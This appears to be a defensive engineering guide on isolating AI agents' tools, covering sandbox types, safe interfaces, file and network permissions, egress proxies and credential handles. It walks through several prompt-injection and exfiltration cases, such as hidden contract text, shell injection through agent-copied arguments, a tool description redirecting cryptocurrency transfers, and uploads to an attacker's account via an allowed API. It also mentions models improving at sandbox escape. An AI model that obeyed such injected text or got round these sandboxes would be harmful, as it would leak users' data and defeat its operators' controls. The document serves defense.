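Microsoft declared MXC generally available on October 7, 2026, and eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reported the release two days later. The label means that Microsoft considers the product ready for general use, but it doesn't show that the isolation boundary holds. Origin's detailed tour of the preview's source code explains how the isolation works and expressly leaves open whether it holds. Anyone who adopted MXC during the preview should check which of the old warnings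 still apply to the container type they use.

Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* describes three modes for setting the permissions. Enforcement mode blocks any operation the policy doesn't allow. Learning mode also blocks these operations but records them in a report, while permissive mode records them and lets them through. A developer could use the reports to complete the inventory of a tool's operations, though the reports are available only for process containers on Windows. A tool left in permissive mode by mistake would appear sandboxed even though MXC blocked nothing.

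MXC protects only agents whose developers have built it in. At release, these included GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw, and Microsoft expected Claude Code to follow.

### What current products choose

Coding agents on a user's own computer mostly use the lighter boundaries. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent uses MXC's process type, which Microsoft recommends for coding because the agent has to respond quickly. Claude Code uses the macOS sandbox and Bubblewrap. Speed is one reason for this choice. Another is that a coding agent has to change the user's project, so even a stronger boundary could protect only what is outside the project.

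Hosted products more often use microVMs, because one company's machines run many customers' agents. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker runs hosted coding agents in microVMs. Microsoft also plans to use microVMs for sensitive data and untrusted code. It mentions research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. If they keep improving, sharing a kernel will offer less protection, even against attackers who couldn't find a kernel flaw themselves.

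InfoQ concluded in June 2026 that no single approach to agent security has won. *Sandboxing and AI*, a November survey by the security engineer akingscote (2026), still lists dozens of technologies and products. He judges that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents but not for testing models' hacking abilities. He prefers several nested layers, including gVisor, with monitoring throughout. The shared-kernel argument supports nesting gVisor inside another boundary, because the two don't fail for the same reason. It gives much less support to adding more rules that all depend on one kernel.

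### A permitted action put to a bad use

Even the strongest of these boundaries can't ensure that a permitted operation serves the user. For example, the supplier's code can still return a false total from inside a microVM.

Microsoft's announcement of MXC describes an agent that updates a website under a policy that lets it change the site's files and read, but not change, the production server's configuration. This would stop the agent from changing the configuration as a shortcut. It wouldn't stop the agent from adding a malicious script to the site's files, which someone may later publish. The agent could also read any password in the configuration. To protect data that an agent is allowed to read, ilSoftware.it recommends narrow permissions and control over the agent's communications.

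Microsoft divides the question of whether an agent shared by several people can do something into four: who is asking, what authority they have, what the tool's environment can reach, and where the credentials are while the tool runs. Replacing a container with a microVM helps with the third question, but it can help with the fourth only if the developer also moves the credentials out of the tool's environment.

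A person can approve the actions that a boundary can't evaluate, but only a few of them. Docker's *The 3Cs* argues that people who are asked to review hundreds of actions can't do it meaningfully and start to ignore the warnings. The document assistant could reasonably ask the user before sending an email, but not before opening each contract.

### Boundaries for the document assistant

The right boundary for each tool depends on where the assistant runs.

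| Tool | On one user's computer | On a server with many users |
|---|---|---|
| PDF extractor | Process sandbox with no network | gVisor or WebAssembly |
| Code runner | MicroVM | MicroVM |
| Web fetcher | Container with an enforced proxy | gVisor with an enforced proxy |
| Mail sender | Separate user account | Separate container for each user |

The code runner most needs its own kernel, because a misled model can run an attack program there directly and try again if it fails, whereas a supplier attacking the kernel through the PDF extractor first needs a flaw in the parser. The code runner's microVM should share only the workspace with the host. It doesn't need a network card, since adding up amounts requires no network access.

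The PDF extractor is the easiest to confine, because it needs one file and returns text. On the user's own computer, Landlock and seccomp or a Bubblewrap container with no network would stop both of the supplier's requests. A server holds other people's contracts as well, so a kernel flaw would do far more damage there, which makes the overhead of gVisor or WebAssembly easier to justify.

For the web fetcher, network rules matter more than the type of boundary. A fetcher with open internet access can send contract text to any server, even from inside a microVM. An enforced proxy limits the fetcher to the sites the proxy allows, even if it runs in a plain container.

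The mail sender's boundary mainly has to keep the other tools out. A separate user account is enough if only that account can read the token and the other tools' compartments are sound. A microVM would add little, because the most likely misuse is an email that the mail sender has permission to send.

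## Designing the interface to isolated code

A boundary has to let some data through. For example, the PDF extractor must receive a contract and return its text, and a compromised parser can use that exchange to attack the harness. The interface is the set of requests and replies that can cross the boundary. It should give the isolated code as little influence as possible over what the harness does next.

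### A worker for the PDF extractor

The developer puts the parser into a small program, the PDF worker, which runs in the extractor's compartment and contains no language model. The agent's model can request two operations from the harness: counting a contract's pages and extracting the text of a range of pages. The following pseudocode shows the extraction operation.

```
extract_text(contract_id, first, last):
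    require first and last are whole numbers
    require 1 <= first <= last and last - first < 20
    path = contract_list[contract_id]   # the harness's own list
    file = open(path, read_only)
    worker = start(["pdf-worker", first, last],
                   input=file, environment=empty,
                   network=none, memory=512 MB)
    close(file)

    reply = read(worker.output, max=2 MB, timeout=20 s)
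    destroy(worker)
    if reply is late, too long or incomplete: fail

    pages = parse_json(reply)
    require pages is a list of (last - first + 1) strings
    require each string has at most 20,000 characters
    return pages
```

The model picks a contract by its number in a list, and the harness looks up the path and opens the file. In the inventory, opening a file scored 2 because a misled model could name any file. The model can now choose only among the listed contracts, so the control rating and the score both fall to 1.

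The PDF worker receives the contract as an open file handle, so it needs no permission to open files. *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) recommends instead that compartments exchange paths and open files themselves, because two compartments that share a handle can easily disagree about who closes it and when. Its example is C's `FILE*`, a structure in the program's memory that hostile code can corrupt. The worker gets a plain file descriptor, whose details stay in the kernel, and the harness closes its own copy immediately. Sending a path would require giving the worker permission to open files, which is worse here.

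Each limit in the pseudocode prevents a particular failure. The timeout handles bugs such as the infinite loop in PyPDF2, as well as workers that never answer. *SoK: Understanding the Attack Surface in Device Driver Isolation Frameworks* (2024) notes that in MINIX 3, an early operating system with isolated drivers, a faulty driver could break the message protocol and cause a deadlock. The memory limit is for small PDFs whose compressed contents expand to gigabytes. The harness has to enforce the output limit while it reads the reply, because reading the whole reply first may fill the harness's memory.

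If anything fails, including a `require` line, the harness destroys the worker and returns the same short error. It should not use partial text, keep the worker for the next contract, or fall back to a parser in its own process. It should also discard the worker's error messages. In ClawHub skills, whatever the program prints goes into the model's conversation, and Li and colleagues confirmed 22 skills that print a real credential there. The assistant must still tell the user which contract it couldn't read, or the total will be too low without anyone noticing.

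Cleaning up after a crash can be dangerous. The web server Nginx has a privileged master process and less privileged workers that share some memory with it. When a worker crashed, the master released any locks the worker still held. Lefeuvre and colleagues found that a compromised worker could corrupt a lock, crash on purpose and make the master write to the wrong place in its own memory. The damage was small, since the master overwrote only bytes that matched the worker's process number, but the flaw had been there for a decade. The PDF worker shares no memory with the harness, so the harness has no shared state to clean up after a crash.

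### Naming operations instead of accepting code

A more flexible extractor might accept a short script, such as one that finds the total on a contract's last page. Anyone who could influence the script would then control the worker without needing a flaw in the parser.

One ClawHub skill for reading e-books has this design. It sends excerpts from the book to a language model, asks for a Python function that finds the chapters, and runs the function without restrictions. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can hide an instruction in the book that makes the model add hostile code. If the function fails, the skill sends the error back to the model and tries again, which gives the attacker up to three more attempts.

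Filtering code before running it is a weak substitute for isolating it. In the sandbox tests, three skills used their own filters to restrict the code they would evaluate, and the researchers bypassed all three. The filters do make an attack harder, because each bypass needed an input written for that particular filter.

The operations should also be narrow. *Threadbox* (2025) describes a way to sandbox single Python functions and tries it on magic-wormhole, a program for sending files between computers. One of the program's functions handles incoming text, files and folders, so it needs permission to write files, although text alone would not require it. A separate function for text could run without that permission.

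The code runner has to be an exception because its purpose is to run code. Its interface can't restrict what that code does, so its microVM has to.

### Argument lists instead of shell commands

A shell is a program that interprets text commands. If a command contains `$(...)`, the shell first runs whatever is inside the parentheses and replaces the expression with the output. Suppose an agent books travel by running a shell command that ends in a city name, and an attacker's email gives the destination as Paris followed by a hostile command inside `$(...)`. If the agent copies that destination into its command, the shell runs the hostile command before it starts the travel program. Putting the destination in double quotes doesn't help, because the shell still runs `$(...)` inside them.

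The harness can avoid the problem by having the operating system start the program directly, with each argument passed as a separate string. Without a shell to interpret them, the dollar sign and parentheses are just characters in the city name.

Li and colleagues tested how much this matters with a live agent. They randomly sampled 200 ClawHub skills that their code scan had flagged for possibly running agent input as a command or as code. The agent used each skill while processing content that contained a harmless test command. In three trials per skill, the command was just placed in a data field. In three more, the content also told the agent to pass the field on unchanged.

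The test command ran in 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those, the agent had copied the command into its own shell command, so the shell ran it before the skill started, whether or not the skill had a flaw. For 56 of the 97, the researchers' manual review had already classed the scan's warning as a false alarm.

They then attacked each of the 97 skills again under two conditions in the same container. In one, the agent kept its shell. In the other, it had a tool that takes a program name and a list of arguments and rejects direct calls to a shell.

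| When the test command ran | Skills, out of 97 |
|---|---|
| With and without the shell | 10 |
| Only with the shell | 82 |
| Only without the shell | 0 |
| Neither time | 5 |

In the 10 skills where the command ran even without a shell, it had reached a flaw in the skill's own code. These skills make up 5.0% of the original 200. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a missing package stopped the attack in 18 other skills, which the researchers didn't retest. The more useful result for a developer is that replacing one tool in the harness stopped 82 of 92 attacks without a change to any skill.

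The 48.5% figure is weak evidence about today's agents. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that is far behind the models people now use for this work. A better model would probably pass on fewer attacks. In a pilot with five skills, the larger gpt-4o refused to pass on values that were obviously code, even when the content included instructions to do so. The sample was also limited to flagged skills, which make up less than 2% of the registry.

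But relying on the model to catch hostile arguments is risky. In the pilot, gpt-4o-mini rewrote ordinary phrases such as city names, and all nine attacks through them failed unless an explicit instruction accompanied the value. It left URLs and dates unchanged, and attacks through those worked. The comparison with and without a shell should hold better for later models than the 48.5% figure, because a shell expands a command the same way whichever model wrote it.

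Passing arguments as a list doesn't protect a program that builds a shell command itself. One company travel skill on ClawHub does this in nine places. Many programs will also treat an argument that starts with a hyphen as an option. The PDF worker avoids both problems, since its only arguments are two numbers that the harness has already checked.

### Reply formats that can run code

Python's pickle format stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One of these instructions can call any function that Python can import, including the one that runs shell commands. If the harness loads a pickle from a compromised worker, the worker can run code in the harness, with the harness's permissions. Checking the object after loading doesn't prevent this, because the code runs during loading.

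Developers can easily use pickle without meaning to. Python's standard module for running work in several processes, `multiprocessing`, pickles each result in the child process and unpickles it in the parent. A developer who uses it to move the PDF parser into a separate process has given the parser a way to run code in the harness. Some YAML loaders have a similar problem because they can create arbitrary Python objects from a text file.

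JSON is safer because it can only represent text, numbers, true or false, empty values, lists and named fields. The harness still has to parse a reply that an attacker may have written, so it enforces the size limit before parsing. But a JSON parser is much smaller than a PDF parser, and the reply only needs to contain a list of strings.

### Flaws in the interfaces of existing software

Data in a safe format can still have unsafe contents. Lefeuvre and colleagues give the best measure of how badly ordinary software handles replies from a hostile library. Their program, ConfFuzz, sits between two parts of a running application and treats one as compromised. It changes the values that part sends, such as lengths, memory addresses and error codes, and checks for crashes in the other.

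Testing found 629 distinct flaws across 39 combinations of an application and a component that someone might want to isolate. Only three combinations had none. More than three quarters had at least one flaw that made the trusted side write to memory it shouldn't have.

Two of the combinations involved Poppler, a widely used PDF library. In the drawing program Inkscape, ConfFuzz found four flaws, all of which could make the program write to an address the attacker chose. It found nine in the document viewer Okular, although the test used only 24 of the 379 functions in the interface. Isolating Poppler behind its existing interface would therefore still leave a compromised parser several ways to attack the program that uses it.

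Passing simple data through an interface matters more than keeping its number of functions small. The researchers found no correlation between the size of an interface and its number of flaws. In the Apache web server, an interface with a single function had 71 flaws. That function gives an add-on module a structure with more than 75 fields, many of them pointing to other parts of the server. Isolating the text-formatting library that the module used, instead of the module itself, gave about one fifth as many crashes. These results are a good reason for the PDF worker to return strings instead of a document object with fonts, links and annotations.

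The three combinations without flaws used two interfaces, one for writing XML and one for logging. In both, data only went into the component, and the researchers confirmed by hand that neither interface offered a way to attack the caller. The PDF extractor can't work this way because it has to return text. The mail sender comes close, since it only has to return whether the message was sent.

The 629 flaws came from programs whose developers had assumed that every library could be trusted, so they don't show that isolated software is usually this weak. A crash also isn't always exploitable. Many of the flaws involve memory addresses or shared locks, which the PDF worker never exchanges with the harness.

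But a separate process doesn't remove such flaws by itself. The research tool Cali can run the Ghostscript library in its own process for the image program ImageMagick, with some memory shared between the two. Ghostscript delivers messages by calling an ImageMagick function, which copies each message to whatever address Ghostscript supplies. A compromised Ghostscript could therefore write anywhere in ImageMagick's memory. The PDF worker's protection comes from copying a plain reply through a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, and from giving the worker no functions to call.

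### When to check

About 42% of the crashes needed more than one altered value. Often, the hostile component returned an error code, which triggered error-handling code in the application that used a second corrupted value. Lefeuvre and colleagues therefore recommend copying and checking everything on arrival, before acting on any of it. If the PDF worker's reply has a status field, the harness should check the whole reply before acting on the status.

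Unchecked data can also damage components other than the one that first receives it. In the download program curl, a compromised library for web traffic could supply a false length that curl then passed to its encryption library, causing a crash. The two libraries never communicate directly. The document assistant has a similar path from the PDF extractor to the code runner. If the model pastes a supplier's name into a Python script, the name could close the string and add code to the script. The harness should put the extracted values in a data file for the script to read.

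### RLBox and Firefox

A check is easy to miss when a reply from isolated code has many parts. Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues isolated six libraries for images, sound, video and compression in the Firefox browser (*Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, 2020). They report making numerous mistakes at first and finding many of them only after they had built a tool, RLBox, to help.

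For example, when Firefox decodes a JPEG image, the decoding library stores the current row number in memory that it shares with the browser. Firefox checks that the number is smaller than the image's height, then reads it again to work out where to put the pixels. A hostile library can change the number between the check and the second reading, and make Firefox write outside the image. Firefox can prevent this by copying the number first, then checking and using only the copy, but in real code the readings were often spread over several functions, and the researchers found it impractical to track the copies by hand.

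RLBox uses the type system of C++, the language most of Firefox is written in, to mark every value from an isolated library as "tainted". Firefox can store tainted numbers or add them, but the results are tainted too. If the code branches on a tainted value, the compiler reports an error. The developer has to write a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns an ordinary one. If the value is in shared memory, RLBox copies it before the validator runs.

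In the six libraries, RLBox flagged 100 places that needed a validator. Many could share one, so the developers wrote only 35, each a few lines long. RLBox also automatically added 138 checks on memory addresses. Isolating a library took a little over two days on average. The researchers found writing the validators the hardest part because it required knowing which values made sense.

RLBox cannot check whether a validator is correct. A validator that accepts everything still compiles, and RLBox also provides a function that removes the label without any check. Its protection therefore depends on a person writing 35 correct functions, which is still much better than relying on that person to find 100 places without help.

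Python has no compiler to reject tainted values, but a developer can get part of the benefit by having the harness put every reply in a wrapper object whose only method takes a validator. Code that tries to use the reply directly will then normally fail the first time it runs.

Frequent calls across an isolation boundary can slow a program down. Firefox and an image library call each other many times per picture, and ordinary process isolation increased page loading times by 167%. Faster signalling and a reserved processor core cut the increase to 13%, and isolating the library inside Firefox's own process cut it to 3%. The PDF worker needs only one request for up to 20 pages, so it can use a simple separate process without this tuning.

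RLBox first reached users in Firefox 74 on Linux and 75 on the Mac, where it isolated the Graphite font library. Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021) announced it for all supported platforms in Firefox 95, with five isolated components by version 96. The JPEG and PNG decoders from the research version were not among them. Mozilla explains that some components are unsuitable for isolation because they share too much memory with the rest of the browser or would slow down too much. It also began paying researchers who find a way out of the sandbox, even if they haven't found a flaw in the library inside. This is sensible because it gets outsiders to attack the interface as if the library were already hostile.

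Similar tools exist for other languages. *CheckedCBox* (2023) describes a compiler that brings tainted types to C. But most isolation tools leave these checks to the developer. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (2024), a survey of the field, calls it a widespread misconception that interface safety is a separate problem from isolation.

Language models may eventually help fix flaws in these interfaces. *Compartmentalization-Aware Automated Program Repair* (Hu, Sun and Olivier, 2026) describes a system that uses ConfFuzz to find a flaw, gives a language model the details and a description of which side to distrust, and runs ConfFuzz again on the model's fix. Repeating the test is important because a fix can be incomplete. In the paper's example, the video program FFmpeg uses a memory address from an isolated library without checking it. Rejecting an empty address prevents one crash, but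 any other invalid address still causes one. Hu, Sun and Olivier have tried the system on only one sample flaw so far, so a developer can't yet rely on it.

### Text that passes every check

Narayan and colleagues let decoded pixels into Firefox without a validator. This is safe because any bytes make a valid picture, and the worst a compromised decoder can do with them is display the wrong one. Contract text can carry a prompt injection because a language model will read it, even though almost any string is valid text.

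The PDF worker's checks on length and format can't block the supplier's line of white text, because it is a normal string of normal length. So the harness should send the PDF's text only to the separate model context that reads contracts and can't send email.

The next check can be much stricter, because that context returns only three values per contract. The supplier's number must be on the user's list, the currency must be one of the codes the user works with, and the amount must be a positive number below a set limit. These checks leave almost no room for an instruction. To detect a false amount within the limit, the harness would also need a second source, such as the user's own purchase orders.

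### Paths and destinations

Isolated code should never choose where the trusted side reads, writes or sends data. If the harness used a file name suggested by the PDF worker for the extracted text, a compromised worker could give the path of one of the user's start-up scripts, and the harness would overwrite the script using its own permissions. The harness should choose the name itself. It also shouldn't fetch web addresses at the worker's request, even for an image that a PDF refers to, because a compromised worker could put contract text into the address and send it out despite having no network access.

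Security researchers call this a confused deputy, when a program misuses its own permission on behalf of someone who doesn't have it. The danger also exists when the isolated code is what needs protecting. Several research projects have isolated the encryption library OpenSSL, or just the part that handles keys, so that a compromised application can't read the secret keys. Lefeuvre and colleagues extracted keys through both interfaces. One attack uses the inner interface, which lets the caller choose which part of memory to encrypt and with which key. An attacker can ask it to encrypt the secret key with a key they already know, then decrypt the result.

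The document assistant's mail sender has the same problem, because it holds the mail token and takes requests from a model that may be misled. If a request can include the path of a file to attach, an attacker could get the model to attach the file that contains the token. The mail sender should accept only a colleague's entry in the company address book, a subject and a short text. If the user needs to attach a file, the harness can open it from its own list and pass the contents to the mail sender, as it does for the PDF worker.

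## Granting files, network access and credentials

Each compartment should start with no permissions. The developer runs the tool on ordinary work with no files, network access or environment variables, and adds a permission when the tool fails without it. Before adding one, the developer should check that the operation that failed is in the inventory. If the PDF extractor fails because a library couldn't connect to the internet, the developer should find out why the library tried to connect, because parsing a contract doesn't require a connection.

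The developer can't leave these limits to the model. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) connected four models to 122 sensitive tools, including some for managing cloud machines, databases and email. They then injected hostile requests, each with a plausible reason attached. The attacks succeeded 84.80% of the time on average, with a rate of 79.05% against agents that planned the whole task first and 90.55% against agents that decided one step at a time. The agents had no added defenses, and most of the models, including GPT-5, have successors that may resist better. Even so, it would be unwise to give a tool a permission and rely on the model not to misuse it.

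### Files and folders

A mount makes a file or folder on the host appear inside a compartment. If the mount is read-only, the tool can open the files but can't change them. If it is writable, the tool can also create, change and delete files.

A tool can still read every file in a read-only mount, including any secrets. Project folders often contain a `.env` file with passwords, so mounting the whole project gives the tool those passwords. The developer should mount the smallest folder that works, or a single file.

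Some tools check paths in their own code instead, and these checks are easy to get wrong. According to Huang and colleagues, the reference Filesystem server for MCP once compared only the beginning of a path as text. If the permitted folder was `contracts`, this check would also admit a neighboring folder named `contracts-private`. A mount avoids this problem because the neighboring folder isn't in the compartment.

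Writable folders are most dangerous when a program outside the compartment later runs what is in them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives the example of hooks, commands that a coding agent runs automatically at certain moments, often outside its sandbox. A tool that can edit the hooks can escape the sandbox without attacking its boundary. NVIDIA recommends blocking all changes to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace and even if the user approves. Under this rule, users have to edit these files by hand.

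The harness can also expose files outside the mount when it collects the tool's results. Suppose hostile code in the code runner creates a symbolic link called `total.txt` that points to the user's private login key. The link doesn't work inside the microVM because the key isn't there. But if the harness opens `total.txt` from the host and follows the link, it reads the key and may pass it to the model. The harness should refuse to follow links when it collects results.

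### Environment variables

A program normally passes all its environment variables to every program it starts. The harness should instead start each tool with an empty environment and add by name only the variables the tool needs.

Secrets can still get back into the compartment through files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a company's healthcare agents, reports an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, in configuration files that any user could read, and in `.env` files in workspaces. If one of these files is inside the compartment, a shell or library may load the secrets again when it starts.

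If a tool needs a secret, every package in its compartment can read that secret. An API key, the password-like string that many online services use, works for anyone who has it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one using the same key.

### Network destinations

An egress allow-list is the list of network destinations a compartment may contact, with all others blocked. Something outside the compartment has to enforce it, such as a firewall or a proxy that the tool can't bypass.

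Name lookups can leak data even when the list blocks every hostile site. Before a program connects to a site, it usually asks a DNS server for the site's numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can make a compromised tool put a piece of a contract into a name under that domain and look it up. The lookup carries the text to the attacker's DNS server, even if the tool never connects to a site. NVIDIA recommends allowing lookups only through trusted servers. But a trusted server that forwards every lookup would still deliver the text, so the server should answer only for names on the list. An enforced proxy makes this simpler because it can look up the names itself, so the tool needs no DNS access.

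A user may occasionally have to approve a destination that isn't on the list. NVIDIA advises asking again every time, since an attacker can reuse a saved approval. That only works if such requests are rare, so the list should include every destination the tool normally needs.

### AgentBound's permission lists

A developer who installs someone else's MCP server has to find out which permissions it needs. AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, gives each server a manifest, a short file that describes the server and lists the kinds of permission it uses. The idea comes from Android, where apps declare their permissions in a similar file.

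To decide which permissions a manifest could contain, the researchers collected 16 uses of agents from the literature and matched them with Android permissions. They removed the permissions that only make sense on a phone and added some for desktop computers.

| Group | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read or set environment variables, run commands, control processes |
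| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Devices | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, reading or changing the clipboard |

A server's manifest might list permission to read files, but it usually doesn't specify which ones. When the agent first starts the server, the agent has to turn that entry into a specific grant, such as read access to one folder, and the user has to approve it. AgentBound stops the server if the agent requests a kind of permission that the manifest doesn't list. The server's developer can put fixed grants in the manifest, such as the address of the one service the server uses.

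The researchers also built a program that writes manifests. A small model, gpt-5-mini, examined each server's code and documentation and wrote five draft manifests, which GPT-5 combined into one. They ran the program on 296 of the 300 most popular servers in a public directory. This cost about $99, including a second run with Android's own permission list for comparison.

Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing connections, 79.6% environment variables, 74.1% file reading and 49.3% file writing. At least 57% therefore needed to both read files and make outgoing connections, which is enough access to steal data if the grants are broad. For these servers, choosing the right folder and destination matters much more than listing the correct permission types.

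### How accurate the generated manifests are

Bühler and colleagues asked the developers of 96 servers to check their manifests, and 71 never replied. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The paper's accuracy figure of 80.9% counts only the 21 who had decided, 17 of whom accepted. Even if those 21 were a random sample, the true share could be from about 60% to 92%, and developers who answer such requests may not be typical.

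The rejections are useful in themselves. One developer said the server only called online services and didn't need to read files. Another objected to general access to environment variables and wanted the manifest to name the ones the server used.

In a second test, two researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers, 24 each. The generated manifests agreed with theirs on 787 of 816 decisions, about 96.5%. The 816 decisions work out to 17 per server, although the paper lists 18 permissions.

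This figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the decisions were easy. Few servers need Bluetooth or a camera, for example. If a typical server needs about three of the 17 permissions, an empty manifest would be right about 80% of the time. The number of exact matches is more informative. Of the 48 generated manifests, 28 matched the human versions exactly and another 14 had one difference. The worst lacked four permissions. Nobody checked the human versions against a second person's, so some of the differences may be human mistakes.

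If a permission is missing, the server fails and someone notices, but an extra permission can remain for years. The paper reports that 23 of the 29 differences were missing permissions, but its precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.96 suggest that extra permissions were more common, so it isn't clear which error the generator makes more often.

A generated manifest is therefore a good first draft. The developer should compare it with the inventory and check the permission to run commands most carefully, because it can make much of the rest of the list meaningless. In the run with Android's permissions, for example, the generator listed camera or text-message permissions for some servers that only ran commands to control a connected phone.

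### What AgentBound's container stopped

AgentBound runs each server in a Docker container without changing the server's code. It limits file access with mounts, network destinations with firewall rules and environment variables with a list of allowed ones. Devices such as the camera are harder to limit, because a container usually gets either full access to a device or none.

Bühler and colleagues wrote a server that tries to steal the user's private login key. Without restrictions, it read the key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With the proper file limits, it couldn't read the key.

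They then tried malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the fake Google Maps server because the firewall allowed connections only to Google's real address. It also stopped a weather server that used the same trick, and servers that tried to read files or run commands outside their grants. AgentBound stopped all nine attacks that the researchers counted as exceeding the declared limits.

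The perfect score is partly due to the counting method, since a working container should stop anything that exceeds its limits. The manifests for one of the collections were also written by hand during testing. The Google Maps result is stronger evidence because its manifest was generated automatically from the harmless original server.

The failures show that permission lists can't stop attacks that use only permitted access. One server had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which outside text becomes part of a database command. The server needed the database for its normal work, so the hostile command used a permitted connection. In another successful attack, called a puppet attack, the description of a server for telling the time contained instructions for the model to send cryptocurrency transfers to a different wallet. The transfers still went through the usual service, so no limit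 on network destinations could have stopped them.

### Installing packages before closing the network

When an AgentBound container starts, it downloads and installs the server's package from npm or PyPI, and then sets the firewall rules. This order is convenient because the installation needs access to the package registry and the server normally doesn't.

A malicious package can run during installation, as one of the LiteLLM versions from March could. If the granted folders and secrets are already in the container, the package can send them anywhere before the firewall blocks outbound traffic. It might also leave a program running. Many firewalls let existing connections continue, so a connection opened during installation could stay open after the new rules take effect.

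The developer can avoid this by installing the packages in a separate container that has no user data or secrets, then saving the result as an image. The tool starts from that image, with its network rules in place before any of its code runs. The rules should come from outside the container, so nothing inside needs permission to change them.

### Turning names into addresses once

The second weak point is that AgentBound looks up the address of each permitted site once and puts the numerical result in the firewall. Iptables, the Linux firewall program it uses, handles names this way in general. Millar (2021) explained on the firewall project's mailing list that iptables looks up a name when it loads the rule into the kernel.

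Large services often change their IP addresses. If the exchange-rate site's address changes after the web fetcher has started, the firewall blocks the new address and the fetcher stops working. A developer under pressure may then allow a whole range of addresses, which weakens the restriction.

Allowing a fixed address can also permit too much, because many unrelated sites share addresses through content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. A rule meant for one site may allow every other site at that address, possibly including an attacker's.

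An enforced proxy is better because it can check the site's name for every connection and look up the current address itself. For an encrypted connection, it should also check that the server's certificate belongs to the permitted site.

### Working out which files a tool needs

With AgentBound, the user chooses the folders. MCP-FSD, the system that Huang and colleagues used in their study of file access, tries to work out the right folders for each tool.

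1. It reads the command that starts the server and notes the working directory, any folder given as an argument and any environment variable that contains a path.
2. It finds the tool's arguments that accept a path.
3. A language model uses this information and the tool's description to draft a list of permitted folders.
4. The program looks in the tool's code for other paths it uses, such as libraries and system settings, and adds any that the draft lacks.
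5. It divides the result into folders the tool may change and folders it may only read.

The Git server's staging tool received a writable project folder and read-only access to the program's libraries. The folder has to be writable because staging a file changes the records Git keeps there.

MCP-FSD then tests the grants with three calls. The first is an attack without a sandbox, which should return a planted fake credential. The second is an ordinary call inside the sandbox, which should work. The third repeats the attack inside the sandbox and should fail. The researchers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, and all of them passed this test.

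The researchers counted a case only if it passed all three calls, so 150 out of 150 isn't a success rate. Any tool whose normal work broke under the inferred grants would have been left out. One successful ordinary call also doesn't show that the rest of the tool works. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how accurate the inferred folders are.

The fourth step needs care with a server that may be malicious. If the server's code contains the path to the user's login keys, a program that adds the paths it finds could give the server access to those keys. MCP-FSD assumes that the server is honest but flawed, and the step is reasonable in that case. For any other server, a person should review the paths the program added.

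A second flaw in the Git server is the study's best argument for enforcing file limits outside the tool. A tool for creating new projects accepted any folder, including the one that holds the user's login keys. An attacker could turn that folder into a project, and the server's other tools could then read the keys as project files. A check that only confirms each file is in the current project would allow this, but a mount containing only the real workspace would keep the attacker from turning the key folder into a project. The server's developers fixed the flaw by removing the project-creation tool.

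The researchers reported 13 findings to developers, two of them in the Git server. Most of their evidence concerns reading, but in one small test, a server called mcp-architect created a file outside its storage folder. The sandbox blocked the same attempt.

### How data leaves through an allowed site

An allow-list controls which sites a tool can contact but not what it does there. InfoQ (2026) describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that runs code in a virtual machine. A malicious file made Claude upload workspace files to an attacker's account through Anthropic's file-storage service. The allow-list included `api.anthropic.com`, so it did not block the upload.

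Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only that virtual machine's session token. A request with the attacker's credentials now fails even though it goes to a permitted site. The proxy also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

The same problem affects any site where anyone can create an account. An agent that needs GitHub to save code can also publish text there under an attacker's login. To prevent this, the proxy must check the account and the operation as well as the site. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy must decrypt each request, check it and re-encrypt it, and the tool must trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then read everything the tool sends, so it should be a small program in its own compartment.

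### Azure's credential handles

A tool that keeps its own credential can leak it through an allowed site. Microsoft found that allow-lists weren't enough for Azure SRE Agent because the places a thief would use a stolen credential are often the ones the agent has to reach. Its solution is to give the tool a handle, a string that is useless outside the proxy, in place of the real credential. Saving code to GitHub with the program Git works like this:

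1. Git asks for a login in its usual way and receives a handle.
2. Git sends its request with the handle where the token would normally be.
3. A proxy outside the microVM checks that the handle belongs to the tool call now in progress and that nobody has used it before.
4. The proxy checks that the request goes to the approved repository and performs the approved operation, such as updating one branch.
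5. If everything matches, the proxy replaces the handle with a real, short-lived token and forwards the request.
6. The handle stops working when the request is complete.

The real token never enters the microVM, so no package there can read it and the model can't output it. If hostile code sends the handle to another server, the string is meaningless there, and the proxy rejects any attempt to use it on a different repository. This setup requires no changes to Git.

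Hostile code in the microVM could still misuse the handle during the approved call, for instance by saving malicious code to the approved branch. Handles also don't protect secrets that a tool receives as ordinary data, such as the customer's password that the agent memorized. Microsoft describes the design but doesn't publish any tests of it.

Several people may share one agent, so the proxy also needs to identify the user behind each request. In Azure's design, the user's role determines which credentials the proxy may insert. Someone who is only allowed to read settings can't get the agent to change them with an administrator's token.

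### Other ways to keep credentials out

Docker's coding-agent sandboxes use a simpler version. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the sandbox contains a placeholder, and a proxy on the host adds the real key to requests for certain sites. The placeholder isn't tied to one call or operation. The GitHub key, for example, works for six sites, including the one for publishing short pieces of text. Azure's proxy would refuse that site if the approved operation was updating a repository. Docker's version is much easier to set up, but a misled agent can do more with it.

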